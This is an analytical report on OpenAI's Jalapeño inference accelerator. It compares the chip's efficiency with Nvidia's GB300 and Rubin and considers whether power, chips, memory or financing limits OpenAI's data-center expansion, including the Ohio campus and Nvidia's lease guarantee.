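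Jalapeño might also gain on agent work. Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin's larger and faster memory to help it do well there. Per all-in kilowatt, Jalapeño has about 1.7 to 1.9 times as much memory as Rubin, and more bandwidth. But Nvidia has published a figure for agent work, while OpenAI's published tests of Jalapeño used short, unrelated requests.

OpenAI could also add Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX systems to its Rubin racks to produce very fast answers. NVIDIA (2026) named Nebius as the first cloud company to adopt them. Huang said on the call that Groq systems have much lower throughput and a higher cost per token, so they suit premium services, and that most data centers will use only Vera Rubin. Groq therefore competes with Jalapeño on very fast answers, where Jalapeño is strongest, but it is not an efficient way to serve ordinary traffic.

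Nvidia may not be able to supply as many Rubins as OpenAI wants. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028, the end of Nvidia's 2028 fiscal year. If OpenAI cannot get enough Rubins for a site, the alternative to Jalapeño is an older chip or an empty rack, so Jalapeño is worth more than the comparison with Rubin suggests.

### Chips from Google, Amazon and Microsoft

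Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia are the most similar to Jalapeño, since each comes from a company that runs AI services on its own chips. A fair comparison would need the same model, prompt lengths and basis for measuring power, and OpenAI's published results don't include any of these chips.

Shan and colleagues say that Jalapeño beats every Google chip they could test, but they give no figures. On 10 August, SemiAnalysis was still waiting for results from TPUv7, a recent Google chip, so the claim may cover only older ones. Shan and colleagues also say Jalapeño adopted HBM4 memory before the TPU or Trainium. That gives it more memory bandwidth per package than any shipping accelerator with older memory, although bandwidth per package does not measure efficiency.

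The TPU and Trainium may share some of Jalapeño's speed advantage over Nvidia in answering users. Ibarra and colleagues report that messages between Blackwell accelerators take several times as long as messages between TPUs or Trainiums, and such delays matter most when a system serves few users. But Shan and colleagues point out that the TPU and Trainium both use very large grids of arithmetic units, which can need big batches to stay busy. They also say Microsoft's chip program has made little progress, even though it started well before OpenAI's.

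## Finding out whether electricity is what limits OpenAI

The efficiency ratios matter most if OpenAI keeps adding chips to a site until the power runs out. Its sites probably work this way in 2026, because getting a new grid connection can take several times as long as building a new data center. This is less certain for late 2027, when most of the Jalapeños should arrive, because memory chips may be harder to get than power by then.

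### Why the scarce input decides what the gain is worth

A hypothetical site with 100 megawatts at the meter could power about 47,000 GB300s or 67,000 Jalapeños, if the operator can get that many. Each GB300 package needs 2.12 kilowatts at the meter, and each Jalapeño needs about 1.5, the middle of its estimated range. The table shows the site's output on DeepSeek R1, calculated from the per-package throughput in OpenAI's tests.

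| Packages the operator can get | Output with GB300 (million tokens per second) | Output with Jalapeño (million tokens per second) | Higher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 660 | 550 | GB300, by 20% |
| 57,000 | 778 | 784 | About even |
| 80,000 | 778 | 917 | Jalapeño, by 18% |

With 40,000 packages of either chip, the operator runs out of chips before it runs out of power, so the better choice is the GB300, which does more work per package. Jalapeño becomes the better choice only if the operator can get more than about 57,000 of them.

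If chips are the limit, better efficiency still lowers the electricity bill, but the savings are small compared with the cost of the equipment. Matching 1,000 GB300s takes 1,200 Jalapeños, which need about 320 kilowatts less at the meter. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that saves about $170,000 a year. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA) (Spencer and Singh, 2026), puts the cost of a leading AI data center at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, chips included, or $85 million to $106 million for the 1,000 GB300s.

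If power is the limit, the operator can use the same 320 kilowatts to run another 213 Jalapeños and serve 18 percent more tokens.

### What caps the power at a site

A data center can use only as much power as the weakest part of its electrical and cooling systems can handle. Electricity arrives over the utility's lines at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. It then passes through switchgear and backup batteries to the racks, and the cooling system has to remove nearly all of it as heat. An operator who gets 50 more megawatts from the utility can't use them unless the cooling system can remove the extra heat.

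Spencer and Singh's waiting times show why the grid is usually the slowest part:

| What the operator needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| The data center itself | 1–2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years on average |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| A grid connection | as long as 5–10 years in many places |

Before a utility connects a load as big as a small city's, it has to check whether its lines, substations and power plants can handle it, and then build whatever is missing. Some utilities have stopped taking applicants. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from NYU DRI, an institute at New York University, reports that AEP Ohio paused all new data-center connections because its grid could not absorb the load.

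NYU DRI reports that waits for transformers now stretch to four or five years, longer than the IEA's figure. The two may be compatible, since the IEA's figure is an average. NYU DRI also says that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data-center capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation because of a shortage of power hardware.

Backup equipment also limits how much load a data center can add. Data centers typically aim to run at least 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Even in rich countries, power outages can total a few minutes to 10 hours a year, so operators install batteries and generators. They need more of both whenever they add load.

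Local opposition can stop a project that has everything else it needs. Spencer and Singh cite a count of 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

A building's power limit lasts longer than any generation of chips. If OpenAI fills a building to that limit today, a more efficient chip will still help there in 2028, however chip supply changes.

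### Going around the grid with gas

Developers who can't wait for the grid can build a power plant on the site, usually with gas turbines. The industry calls this "behind the meter" because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Shan and colleagues cite Colossus 2, a data center built by Elon Musk's company xAI, which relies heavily on its own generation while its grid connection lags far behind. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in just 122 days.

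On-site power is expensive because turbines break down and need maintenance, so a site needs spares. If a site needs 1,000 megawatts and has twenty 50-megawatt turbines, each available 85 percent of the time, an average of three are out at once, and sometimes more. Spencer and Singh calculate that a 1,000-megawatt data center needs 1,300 to 1,700 megawatts of turbines to be as reliable as one on the grid.

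The spares cost money even when they are idle. With turbines that are available 85 percent of the time, on-site power in the United States costs about $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour. Large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. In Europe, where gas is more expensive, on-site power costs $190 to $300.

An operator with chips ready to install would probably still pay for on-site gas, because leaving the chips uninstalled wastes nearly all of the money spent on them. A kilowatt of load uses 8.76 megawatt-hours over a year of continuous running, so on-site gas adds roughly $1,050 to $1,400 per kilowatt per year. The data center and its chips cost $8,000 to $10,000 per kilowatt per year if the operator spreads the capital cost over five years, so gas adds 11 to 18 percent.

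The bigger problem is getting turbines. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 gigawatts of them a year, and data centers compete for these with utilities around the world. Spencer and Singh used satellite images to track 50 gigawatts of planned on-site power plants, nearly all in the United States. In February 2026, construction had not started on three-quarters of that capacity, and the completed share had not grown in a year.

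They expect 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030. After allowing for spares, that would supply 9 to 20 gigawatts of data-center demand. In the United States, on-site gas would cover 6 to 13 percent of the growth in data-center capacity. It can therefore power a site whose developer already has turbines on order, but most new sites will still need the grid.

Turbines also respond too slowly to sudden changes in power demand from AI work. In one case, the load from a group of machines training a model rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A typical fast-starting turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output, so the operator needs batteries as well.

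### The case that power is the limit

Shan and colleagues say that power limits OpenAI, and they quote an Nvidia talk at Hot Chips: "The data center is power limited today." In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, the Washington think tank CSIS also calls electricity the tightest constraint on US computing capacity.

Some of these statements come from companies with something to sell. Scarce power gives Nvidia's customers a reason to replace working chips with its newest ones. OpenAI also benefits when buyers judge chips by output per watt. It did not say in its August post that its own sites were short of electricity. SemiAnalysis has less at stake, but it presumably learned about OpenAI's position from OpenAI.

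Epoch AI is the best-known doubter. In December 2025 it ran an article by Anson Ho and three colleagues on why power is "less of a bottleneck than you think", which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists among its publications. Ostrovsky's later guide asks whether US generation will keep up with data centers and answers "probably". The argument has three steps:

1. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can also afford expensive electricity.
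2. That money will bring in new supply, especially gas turbines and solar panels with batteries.
3. The existing grid has room to spare most of the time, because utilities build it for the few hours a year when demand is highest.

The third step could matter most. Ostrovsky reports that data centers could free up 76 gigawatts on the US grid by partly shutting down at peak times. This would cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, the equivalent of a complete shutdown for about 22 hours a year.

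Ostrovsky concedes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. A chatbot company also has many users online during a heat wave, when the grid is under most strain. But eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that SEAB, which advises the US energy secretary, thinks some inference requests could be sent to regions with less strained grids, as long as a short delay doesn't matter. OpenAI could do this only if it had idle chips in those regions.

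The first two steps are weaker over the next couple of years. A high price eventually brings more turbines, but a buyer ordering today would wait about five years for one. Ostrovsky also acknowledges that grid connection points have held back AI companies.

Much of the disagreement arises because the sources address different questions. Epoch AI asks whether the United States can generate enough electricity by 2030, while OpenAI needs a particular building to have power by a particular month. Epoch AI's conclusion about the country can therefore be right even if Shan and colleagues are right about OpenAI. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, accepts that the country has enough electricity and says the problem is getting it to the right place. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, also says that transmission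 and grid connections can take years.

### What the forecasts assume

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. It multiplied each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. The multiplier for a GB300 is only about 1.5, based on SemiAnalysis's all-in power figure, so the same method would probably overstate how much power the newest racks need.

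Ostrovsky says that if current trends continue, AI data centers in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The IEA expects much slower growth. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it forecasts that all the world's data centers, including those that don't run AI, will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. If 100 gigawatts of US data centers ran at 75 percent of capacity, they would use about 660 terawatt-hours a year by themselves.

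Part of the difference is that Ostrovsky's figure extends a trend in demand, while the IEA allows for shortages of chips and grid equipment. So far, the shortages have slowed the largest projects less than you might expect from the waiting times. Epoch AI found that the record for electrical power available to computing equipment at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

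### The case that chips will be the limit by 2027

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a February 2026 interview that the industry had moved from a chip shortage to a power shortage in 2024 and 2025 and would return to a chip shortage by 2027, according to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (2026).

He argues that money can speed up the supply of power more easily than the supply of chips. A developer in a hurry can pay double for a turbine, or use some of the million diesel engines that Cummins makes each year. Chip buyers can't buy extra production in the same way, because TSMC, which makes the main dies for both Jalapeño and Nvidia's accelerators, has no spare capacity, and memory makers have barely expanded since 2022.

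The IEA's evidence on memory supports Patel. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes three times as much factory capacity to make as the same amount of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes around two years to bring into operation, so the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

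Spencer and Singh cite an estimate that production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. That is close to the rate at which the IEA expects the world to add data-center capacity, so a small delay in either power or memory could make it the limit.

Patel's forecast doesn't contradict what his colleagues wrote in August, because Shan and colleagues were describing OpenAI's situation at the time and Patel was talking about 2027. But 2027 is also when OpenAI will install most of its Jalapeños. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeños, and the first hurdle they list is how many it can produce. So the supply of Jalapeños will probably limit how many OpenAI installs in the early months, even if power limits its fleet as a whole.

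### The case that money will be the limit

Spencer and Singh estimate that the world will spend $3.9 trillion on data centers between 2026 and 2030, which is more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. The largest cloud companies announced $715 billion of capital spending for 2026, 75 percent more than in 2025. This spending will absorb almost all the cash their businesses generate, so they are borrowing more.

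OpenAI is exposed to this through its partners. Shan and colleagues say it is working with "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialize in AI computing, to deploy Jalapeño. Investors were already losing confidence in these companies before AI shares fell in autumn 2026. By February, the neoclouds that Spencer and Singh followed had lost almost all the market value they had gained since March 2025. A company whose shares have fallen has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and may pay more to borrow.

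Patel thought in February that OpenAI's finances were sound, and Shan and colleagues wrote in August that its budget was not what limited it. Both judgments predate the autumn fall, so they are weak evidence about 2027.

A shortage of money would also ease the other limits. If weaker companies cancel projects, they give up their places in the queues for turbines, transformers and memory, and a company that can still raise money will get all of these more easily. For a company that can't raise money, tokens per dollar is the measure that matters, and SemiAnalysis rates Jalapeño and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin about even on it.

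### How the ranking changes with the scarce input

Each figure in the table is Jalapeño's peak throughput per unit of an input, divided by the Nvidia chip's. A figure above 1 means that Jalapeño has higher peak throughput for the same amount of that input.

| Scarce input | DeepSeek R1, against GB300 | Kimi K2.5, against GB300 | GPT-OSS 120B, against GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, by chip rating | 1.67 | 1.53 | 1.90 |
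| Power, by estimated rack draw | 1.1–1.3 | 1.0–1.2 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Packages | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1.11 |
| Large compute dies | 1.67 | 1.53 | 2.22 |
| HBM capacity | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Rack positions | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

Jalapeño does best when the limit is power or the number of large compute dies. The GB300 has two of these dies and Jalapeño has one, so the per-die ratio is twice the per-package ratio. The per-die ratio equals the ratio per rated watt because both chips are rated at 700 watts per die. These two ratios differ for the GB200 because it is rated at 600 watts per die.

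The HBM figures come from dividing each package's throughput by its memory capacity. On DeepSeek R1:

Jalapeño: 13,750 ÷ 216 = 63.7 tokens per second per gigabyte

GB300: 16,490 ÷ 288 = 57.3 tokens per second per gigabyte

Per gigabyte of HBM, Jalapeño leads by 11 percent on DeepSeek R1 and by 2 percent on Kimi K2.5. The GB200 is very slightly ahead on GPT-OSS, assuming it has 192 gigabytes. These gaps are small enough to depend on the units. Jalapeño's published capacity is in gibibytes, which are 7 percent larger than gigabytes, but the calculation treats the units as equal because both capacities come to 36 per memory stack. If Nvidia's figure is in true gigabytes, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 shrinks to 4 percent and the GB300 leads by 5 percent on Kimi K2.5. A shortage of HBM therefore gives neither Jalapeño nor Nvidia's chips a clear advantage.

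Jalapeño does worst on rack positions because each rack of its chips needs a second rack for host computers. That is acceptable as long as OpenAI has plenty of floor space.

The comparison with Rubin is less favorable to Jalapeño. Rubin's compute dies are about the same size as Jalapeño's and come from the same TSMC process, so the two chips need the same production lines. Each Rubin die is rated at 1.3 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as Jalapeño's, and Rubin has about twice as much arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM. If TSMC's output or HBM is the limit in 2027, the industry as a whole could probably serve more tokens at peak throughput by making Rubins instead of Jalapeños.

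OpenAI's position is different because it doesn't decide how TSMC and the memory makers divide their output among customers. If Nvidia can't sell OpenAI as many chips as OpenAI wants, any Jalapeños that OpenAI gets through Broadcom add to its computing capacity.

That extra capacity could be worth far more than the efficiency gain. At a site that is short of power, where efficiency matters most, each Jalapeño uses 1.5 kilowatts that would otherwise run 0.71 of a GB300. OpenAI gains 13,750 tokens per second on DeepSeek R1 and gives up about 11,670, for a net gain of about 2,080. At a site with spare power but no more Nvidia chips to put in it, OpenAI gains the full 13,750, more than six times as much. Across the estimated range for Jalapeño's power, 1.4 to 1.6 kilowatts, the multiple is between about 5 and 11.

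### How an outsider can tell which limit binds

Rising demand doesn't reveal which input is scarce. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them, but that would happen with a shortage of power, chips or money. These signs are more useful:

- **What is waiting for what.** Accelerators piling up in warehouses point to a shortage of power or buildings. Finished buildings with power and no racks point to a shortage of chips.
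- **What happens to old chips.** An operator short of power will remove working accelerators to make room for more efficient ones. An operator short of chips will keep the old ones running.
- **How hard operators run their chips.** Meta's plan to limit its GB200s to 80 percent of their rated power makes sense if power is scarce. With spare power and too few chips, Meta would run each one at its full rating.
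- **How fully sites use their connections.** Spencer and Singh cite research showing that large cloud companies' data centers use an average of 75 percent of their grid-connected capacity over a year, and smaller shared ones 57 percent. Some of the rest is a reserve for peaks. If power is the limit, operators should be working to raise these figures.
- **Where buyers pay extra.** Developers willing to pay three times the grid price for on-site gas are short of power. The tenfold rise in memory prices shows a shortage of chips.
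- **Why projects stop.** Utility filings can show a project waiting for a substation. A developer that has a connection agreement but can't find a lender is short of money.

The signs may differ between sites, since OpenAI could have chips in one state that it can't run until a substation is ready, and an empty hall in another because it doesn't have enough chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI counted 0.3 gigawatts in operation at Stargate, OpenAI's main US data-center project, with six more sites under construction. Satellite images can show when those buildings are finished and when their cooling equipment is installed, but not how many racks are running inside.

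Where OpenAI installs its first large batches of Jalapeños will be better evidence of what limits it. If it removes working Nvidia racks to make room for them, power is almost certainly the limit at that site. If it puts them in halls that have power but no Nvidia chips to fill them, it was short of chips.

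## Working out how much more OpenAI can serve from the same power

If OpenAI moved 100 megawatts of a 10-gigawatt fleet from GB300s to Jalapeños, the fleet's total output would rise by 0.2 to 0.7 percent. Moving one gigawatt would raise it by 2 to 7 percent. The lower figures use the estimated gain for whole racks, and the higher ones use the gain per watt of rated chip power. For now, the benefit depends more on how many Jalapeños OpenAI can install than on each chip's efficiency.

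### The fleet formula

Suppose a fleet has P megawatts of power, and each megawatt handles e tokens per second. OpenAI moves a share s of that power to chips that handle g times as many tokens per megawatt, and leaves the rest of the fleet alone:

Output before: P × e

Output after: P × (1 − s) × e + P × s × g × e

Dividing the second line by the first shows how much total output grows:

1 + s(g − 1)

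On DeepSeek R1, g is 1.67 by rated chip power and about 1.2 by rack power.

| Power moved to Jalapeño | Share of a 10 GW fleet (s) | Extra output if g = 1.67 | Extra output if g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 1% | 0.67% | 0.2% |
| 1 GW | 10% | 6.7% | 2% |

The gain can also be expressed in megawatts, which doesn't require knowing the size of the fleet. At peak throughput, 100 megawatts of Jalapeños would do as much work as 167 megawatts of GB300s if g is 1.67, or 120 megawatts if g is 1.2. OpenAI would gain the equivalent of 67 or 20 megawatts of GB300s without using more power.

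The 20-megawatt gain is the better estimate because a real site has to power whole racks. The gain is 10 to 30 megawatts across the rack-level range of 1.1 to 1.3.

About 735 GB300 racks can run on 100 megawatts of IT power. At their peak on DeepSeek R1, those racks would handle about 97,000 requests per second of the size OpenAI tested. A 20 percent gain would add about 19,000 requests per second, or 1.7 billion a day if the chips stayed at their peak around the clock. Real traffic rises and falls, so the actual daily gain would be lower.

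The formula assumes that the chips OpenAI removes are as efficient as the rest of the fleet. If OpenAI instead replaced old chips that did half as much work per megawatt as a GB300, 100 megawatts of Jalapeños would add as much capacity as 70 megawatts of GB300s. Using the same power for new GB300s would add 50 megawatts of that capacity, so choosing Jalapeño would still add only 20 more than that.

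Against Nvidia's newer Rubin, g is probably below 1. By the earlier estimates, 100 megawatts of Jalapeños would do the work of 50 to 90 megawatts of Rubins at peak throughput.

### Contracted power and operating power

The share s depends on which power we count. In January 2025, OpenAI set a target of securing 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it had passed that target by late April 2026 and had added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days.

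Most of that power was not yet available. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published the same month, lists seven US sites with more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity. Only the one in Abilene, Texas, was running, and developers expected to finish most of the others at the end of 2028.

Abilene has eight buildings with 103 megawatts of IT power each. On 10 September 2026, an executive at Oracle, which owns the chips there, said the company had delivered six of the buildings, or 618 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two started up around 1 November, bringing the total to 824 megawatts. That date is less certain because Oracle had not given one, so Epoch AI inferred it from how long an earlier building had taken.

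Estimates like this can be wrong by a factor of two. In its April report, Epoch AI counted four buildings as operational and put Abilene at 0.6 gigawatts of total facility power. Five days later, Oracle said only 200 megawatts were running. Epoch AI now counts two buildings for that month, or about 0.3 gigawatts of total facility power.

The third and fourth buildings were late. Building permits gave March 2026 as the finish date, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, but Crusoe, the company building the site, indicated in June that they were still not online. Epoch AI dates their start to late May. At the rack-level gain, 100 megawatts of Jalapeños would take about 20 months to add as much output as OpenAI loses from even a two-month delay to 206 megawatts.

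Abilene is only part of OpenAI's fleet, because the company also rents computing from Microsoft, its largest cloud provider, and from others. OpenAI does not appear to have published its total power use in late 2026, or the share that went to inference. That share matters because Jalapeño isn't designed for training. Not all of Abilene's power can be counted as inference power, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there.

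The next table shows how much 100 megawatts of Jalapeños would add to OpenAI's inference output at several possible levels of inference power. These power levels are examples, not estimates.

| Power used for inference | Share moved to Jalapeño | Extra output if g = 1.67 | Extra output if g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 20% | 13.4% | 4% |
| 1 GW | 10% | 6.7% | 2% |
| 2 GW | 5% | 3.4% | 1% |
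| 4 GW | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The first 100 megawatts could therefore matter several times more to OpenAI's users than the calculation based on 10 gigawatts of contracted power implies, although the gain in megawatts is the same in every row.

### The Ohio campus that will use only Nvidia chips

The largest block of power that Jalapeño can't use is in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI agreed in August 2026 to lease about 8 gigawatts of IT power at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data center.

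OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely from existing grid equipment. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, and construction will continue through 2032. OpenAI will pay only for capacity that SB Energy has finished.

Accounts differ on whether Nvidia is the exclusive supplier for the whole campus. OpenAI says the site will host only Nvidia's computing equipment, and the joint announcement, Nvidia (2026), names Nvidia as the exclusive supplier. But The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* reports exclusivity only for the first half, and Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, only for the initial phase.

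Nvidia's quarterly report to US regulators, Nvidia (2026), says that the site will be exclusive, "subject to limited exceptions" that it doesn't list, in exchange for financial guarantees on the first 4.25 gigawatts. Those 4.25 gigawatts are therefore almost certainly closed to Jalapeño. According to the companies' own statements, the remaining 3.75 gigawatts or so are closed too. Nvidia has an option to support that part, and OpenAI might be able to renegotiate it if Nvidia doesn't use the option.

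The campus won't have any capacity until 2028, so it doesn't affect where OpenAI can put Jalapeños in 2027. After that, it will make Jalapeño a smaller part of the fleet. A gigawatt of Jalapeños is 10 percent of a 10-gigawatt fleet but 5.6 percent of an 18-gigawatt one, so at the rack-level gain, the increase in what the whole fleet can serve falls from 2 percent to 1.1 percent.

The campus could also make room for Jalapeño at OpenAI's other sites. OpenAI plans to use the campus for training as well as for its products. If OpenAI moved training to Ohio, it could use more of its other sites for inference, and some of those might accept Jalapeños.

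### What Nvidia guaranteed, and for how long

A developer borrowing to build a site this large needs to show lenders that someone will pay if the tenant can't. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says leading AI companies are often growing faster than their finances and credit records can support. Nvidia therefore agreed to cover some of the losses if OpenAI defaults, up to $105 billion. Press reports in July had put the guarantee at about $250 billion.

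The guarantee is mainly a promise that the finished buildings will keep a minimum value. According to The Next Web and to Rooprai and Bautzer, in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, it works roughly like this:

1. OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent.
2. SB Energy looks for another tenant at the same price. If it can't find one, it tries to sell the site.
3. Nvidia pays the difference between the guaranteed value and what SB Energy recovers, up to the cap.
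4. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia has paid, though that claim would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

Nvidia can also choose another remedy, such as taking over the lease. It could then put another customer in the buildings and keep its chips running there.

The guarantee doesn't cover the whole cost of the site or everything OpenAI owes. It takes effect in nine phases, each starting when SB Energy completes a part of the data center and the lease on that part begins. Nvidia expects the first phase to begin in its 2029 fiscal year, which covers most of calendar 2028. Nvidia's exposure then shrinks over the life of each lease, and ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

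Each lease runs for 20 years. Nvidia's quarterly report refers to "each phase's 20-year lease term", and OpenAI and the joint announcement give the same length, although Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* gives 10 years. Nvidia expects the guaranteed phases to open between 2028 and 2030, so their leases should end between 2048 and 2050.

The deal also shows a weakness in the fleet formula, which assumes that OpenAI gets the same amount of power whichever chip it uses. In Ohio, choosing Nvidia's chips helped OpenAI get the power. If OpenAI could not have financed the site without Nvidia, the alternative to 4.25 gigawatts of Nvidia chips was a smaller or later site, and a 20 percent gain from Jalapeño would not have made up for that.

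### How much room is left for Jalapeño

Nvidia puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing through 2030, or about 16 if Nvidia extends its support to the whole Ohio campus. Subtracting the campus leaves roughly 8 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment at other sites.

OpenAI had secured a little over 10 gigawatts in the United States before the Ohio deal. If all 8 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment go to those sites, about 2 gigawatts remain for Jalapeño and every other chip. At the rack-level gain, filling all of that with Jalapeños would add the equivalent of about 400 megawatts of GB300s, or 2 percent of an 18-gigawatt fleet.

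This remainder is only a rough estimate. Some of the Nvidia equipment may be abroad, OpenAI has probably secured more power since April, and the companies may not be measuring power in the same way. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to several gigawatts.

*TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years. That capacity uses AMD's MI455X accelerators, so it adds to OpenAI's total but can't be used to run Jalapeño.

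Replacing chips at existing sites is harder than it looks from the formula, because OpenAI often doesn't own the chips there. Oracle owns the accelerators at Abilene and, under plans announced in 2025, will own the hardware at most of the other Stargate sites. SoftBank will own it at two. To replace working Nvidia racks with Jalapeños, OpenAI would need the agreement of the owner, who would want compensation for hardware that could still earn rent.

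Jalapeño is therefore most likely to go into new buildings. When OpenAI announced the chip in June, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the companies would deploy it in gigawatt-scale data centers "with Microsoft and other partners beginning in 2026". OpenAI has not said how much power any partner has set aside for it.

### When the chips will arrive

In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators by the end of 2029. Jalapeño is the first of several generations, so it will probably account for only part of the 10 gigawatts. The June 2026 announcement promises deployment at "gigawatt scale" over multiple generations, but doesn't repeat the 10-gigawatt figure or give Jalapeño's share.

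If OpenAI still plans on the 10 gigawatts, it will need many more sites that accept its chips. Only about two gigawatts remain, and its commitments to Nvidia alone would use most of the power it is known to have secured.

The schedule for Jalapeño itself starts slowly:

| Time | Planned step |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | First deployment |
| Through January 2027 | OpenAI and its data-center partners collect data on reliability |
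| Next, with no public date | 100 megawatts installed |
| During 2027 | Production rises gradually |
| Late 2027 | Most of the year's chips come out of production |

The first row comes from OpenAI and the others from Shan and colleagues, who reported in August that OpenAI had only engineering samples. As of early December, neither OpenAI nor Broadcom appears to have announced that the first installation is serving users.

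The 100-megawatt goal is a large step up from samples in a lab. By the rack estimates, 100 megawatts of IT power would run about 560 to 620 pairs of Jalapeño racks, with 71,000 to 80,000 chips. A real building would probably hold fewer chips. Each building at Abilene has 103 megawatts for 50,000 Blackwell chips, or 2.06 kilowatts per chip, about a quarter more than the rack figure for a GB200. With the same proportion of extra power per chip, 100 megawatts would run about 57,000 to 64,000 Jalapeños.

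Shan and colleagues expect most of the obstacles to be in hardware and operations: making enough chips, installing them quickly, monitoring them and keeping the system running when parts fail. OpenAI is already working on getting delivered racks into service faster. Jalapeño's chips and trays have built-in spare parts, but a fleet of this size will still have failures every day, and any Jalapeño out of service reduces the gain. If Jalapeños were available 90 percent of the time and GB300s 95 percent, a rack-level gain of 1.2 would fall to 1.14.

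Late production also means the average gain for 2027 will be much smaller than the gain at the end of the year. In an invented schedule, OpenAI has 50 megawatts of Jalapeños running at the end of March, 100 at the end of June, 300 at the end of September and 1,000 at the end of December, with steady growth in between. The average for the year is about 240 megawatts. At the rack-level gain, that adds the equivalent of 48 megawatts of GB300s on average over the year, compared with 200 at the end of December.

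Chips that leave the factory in December also need time to reach a data center and pass tests, so most of the benefit from 2027's production will come in 2028. By then, OpenAI should also have more Rubins to compare them with.

### Why a gigawatt is not a fixed amount of computing

Companies use "gigawatt" for at least three quantities: the capacity of power plants, the power for a whole facility, and the power for its computing equipment, called IT power. In Ohio, SB Energy and SoftBank plan at least 10 gigawatts of power plants to support 8 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI lists the Abilene site at 1.2 gigawatts for the whole facility but 824 megawatts for the computing equipment. The developer of a site in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 gigawatts for the facility.

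The gap between facility power and computing power at the Texas sites is much larger than the roughly 10 percent that new liquid-cooled sites use for overhead, probably because developers size the cooling and power supply for the hottest days. If OpenAI's 10 gigawatts refer to facility power and the gap is similar, the computing equipment gets only about 7 gigawatts. Epoch AI found that developers had not used the two measures consistently across the Stargate sites.

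The amount of computing that a gigawatt of IT power can support varies widely with the chips used. Epoch AI measures computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100s, an older chip, that would have the same peak 8-bit arithmetic speed. By that measure, each gigawatt of facility power supports the equivalent of about 0.8 million H100s at Abilene and 2.1 million at Shackelford County, which should open later with newer hardware. The Shackelford County figure assumes that chips will keep improving at their recent rate.

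H100 equivalents are a poor guide to how much Jalapeño can serve because they leave out its much faster 4-bit arithmetic and its memory bandwidth. Jalapeño's 8-bit speed of 3.4 petaflops equals that of about 1.7 H100s, so a gigawatt of Jalapeño racks comes to 1.2 to 1.4 million H100 equivalents. A gigawatt of IT power at Abilene comes to about the same number, even though Jalapeño's performance per rack watt on GPT-OSS was an estimated 1.3 to 1.5 times that of the GB200, the chip OpenAI says it uses there.

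The number of chips per gigawatt also changes. Nvidia says 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio could power about 1.5 million of its accelerators in each generation, or 2.8 kilowatts each. The same power could run about 2.25 million GB300s, but newer packages do more work and draw more power. The number of chips fixed in a contract would therefore also be a misleading measure of the site's capacity.

Developers and AI companies still write contracts in gigawatts because they can specify power years ahead. A company leasing a building that opens in 2030 knows how much electricity and cooling the building will have, but not which chips will be on sale. Nvidia expects to replace the chips at the Ohio campus several times over 20 years, getting more output from the same power each time.

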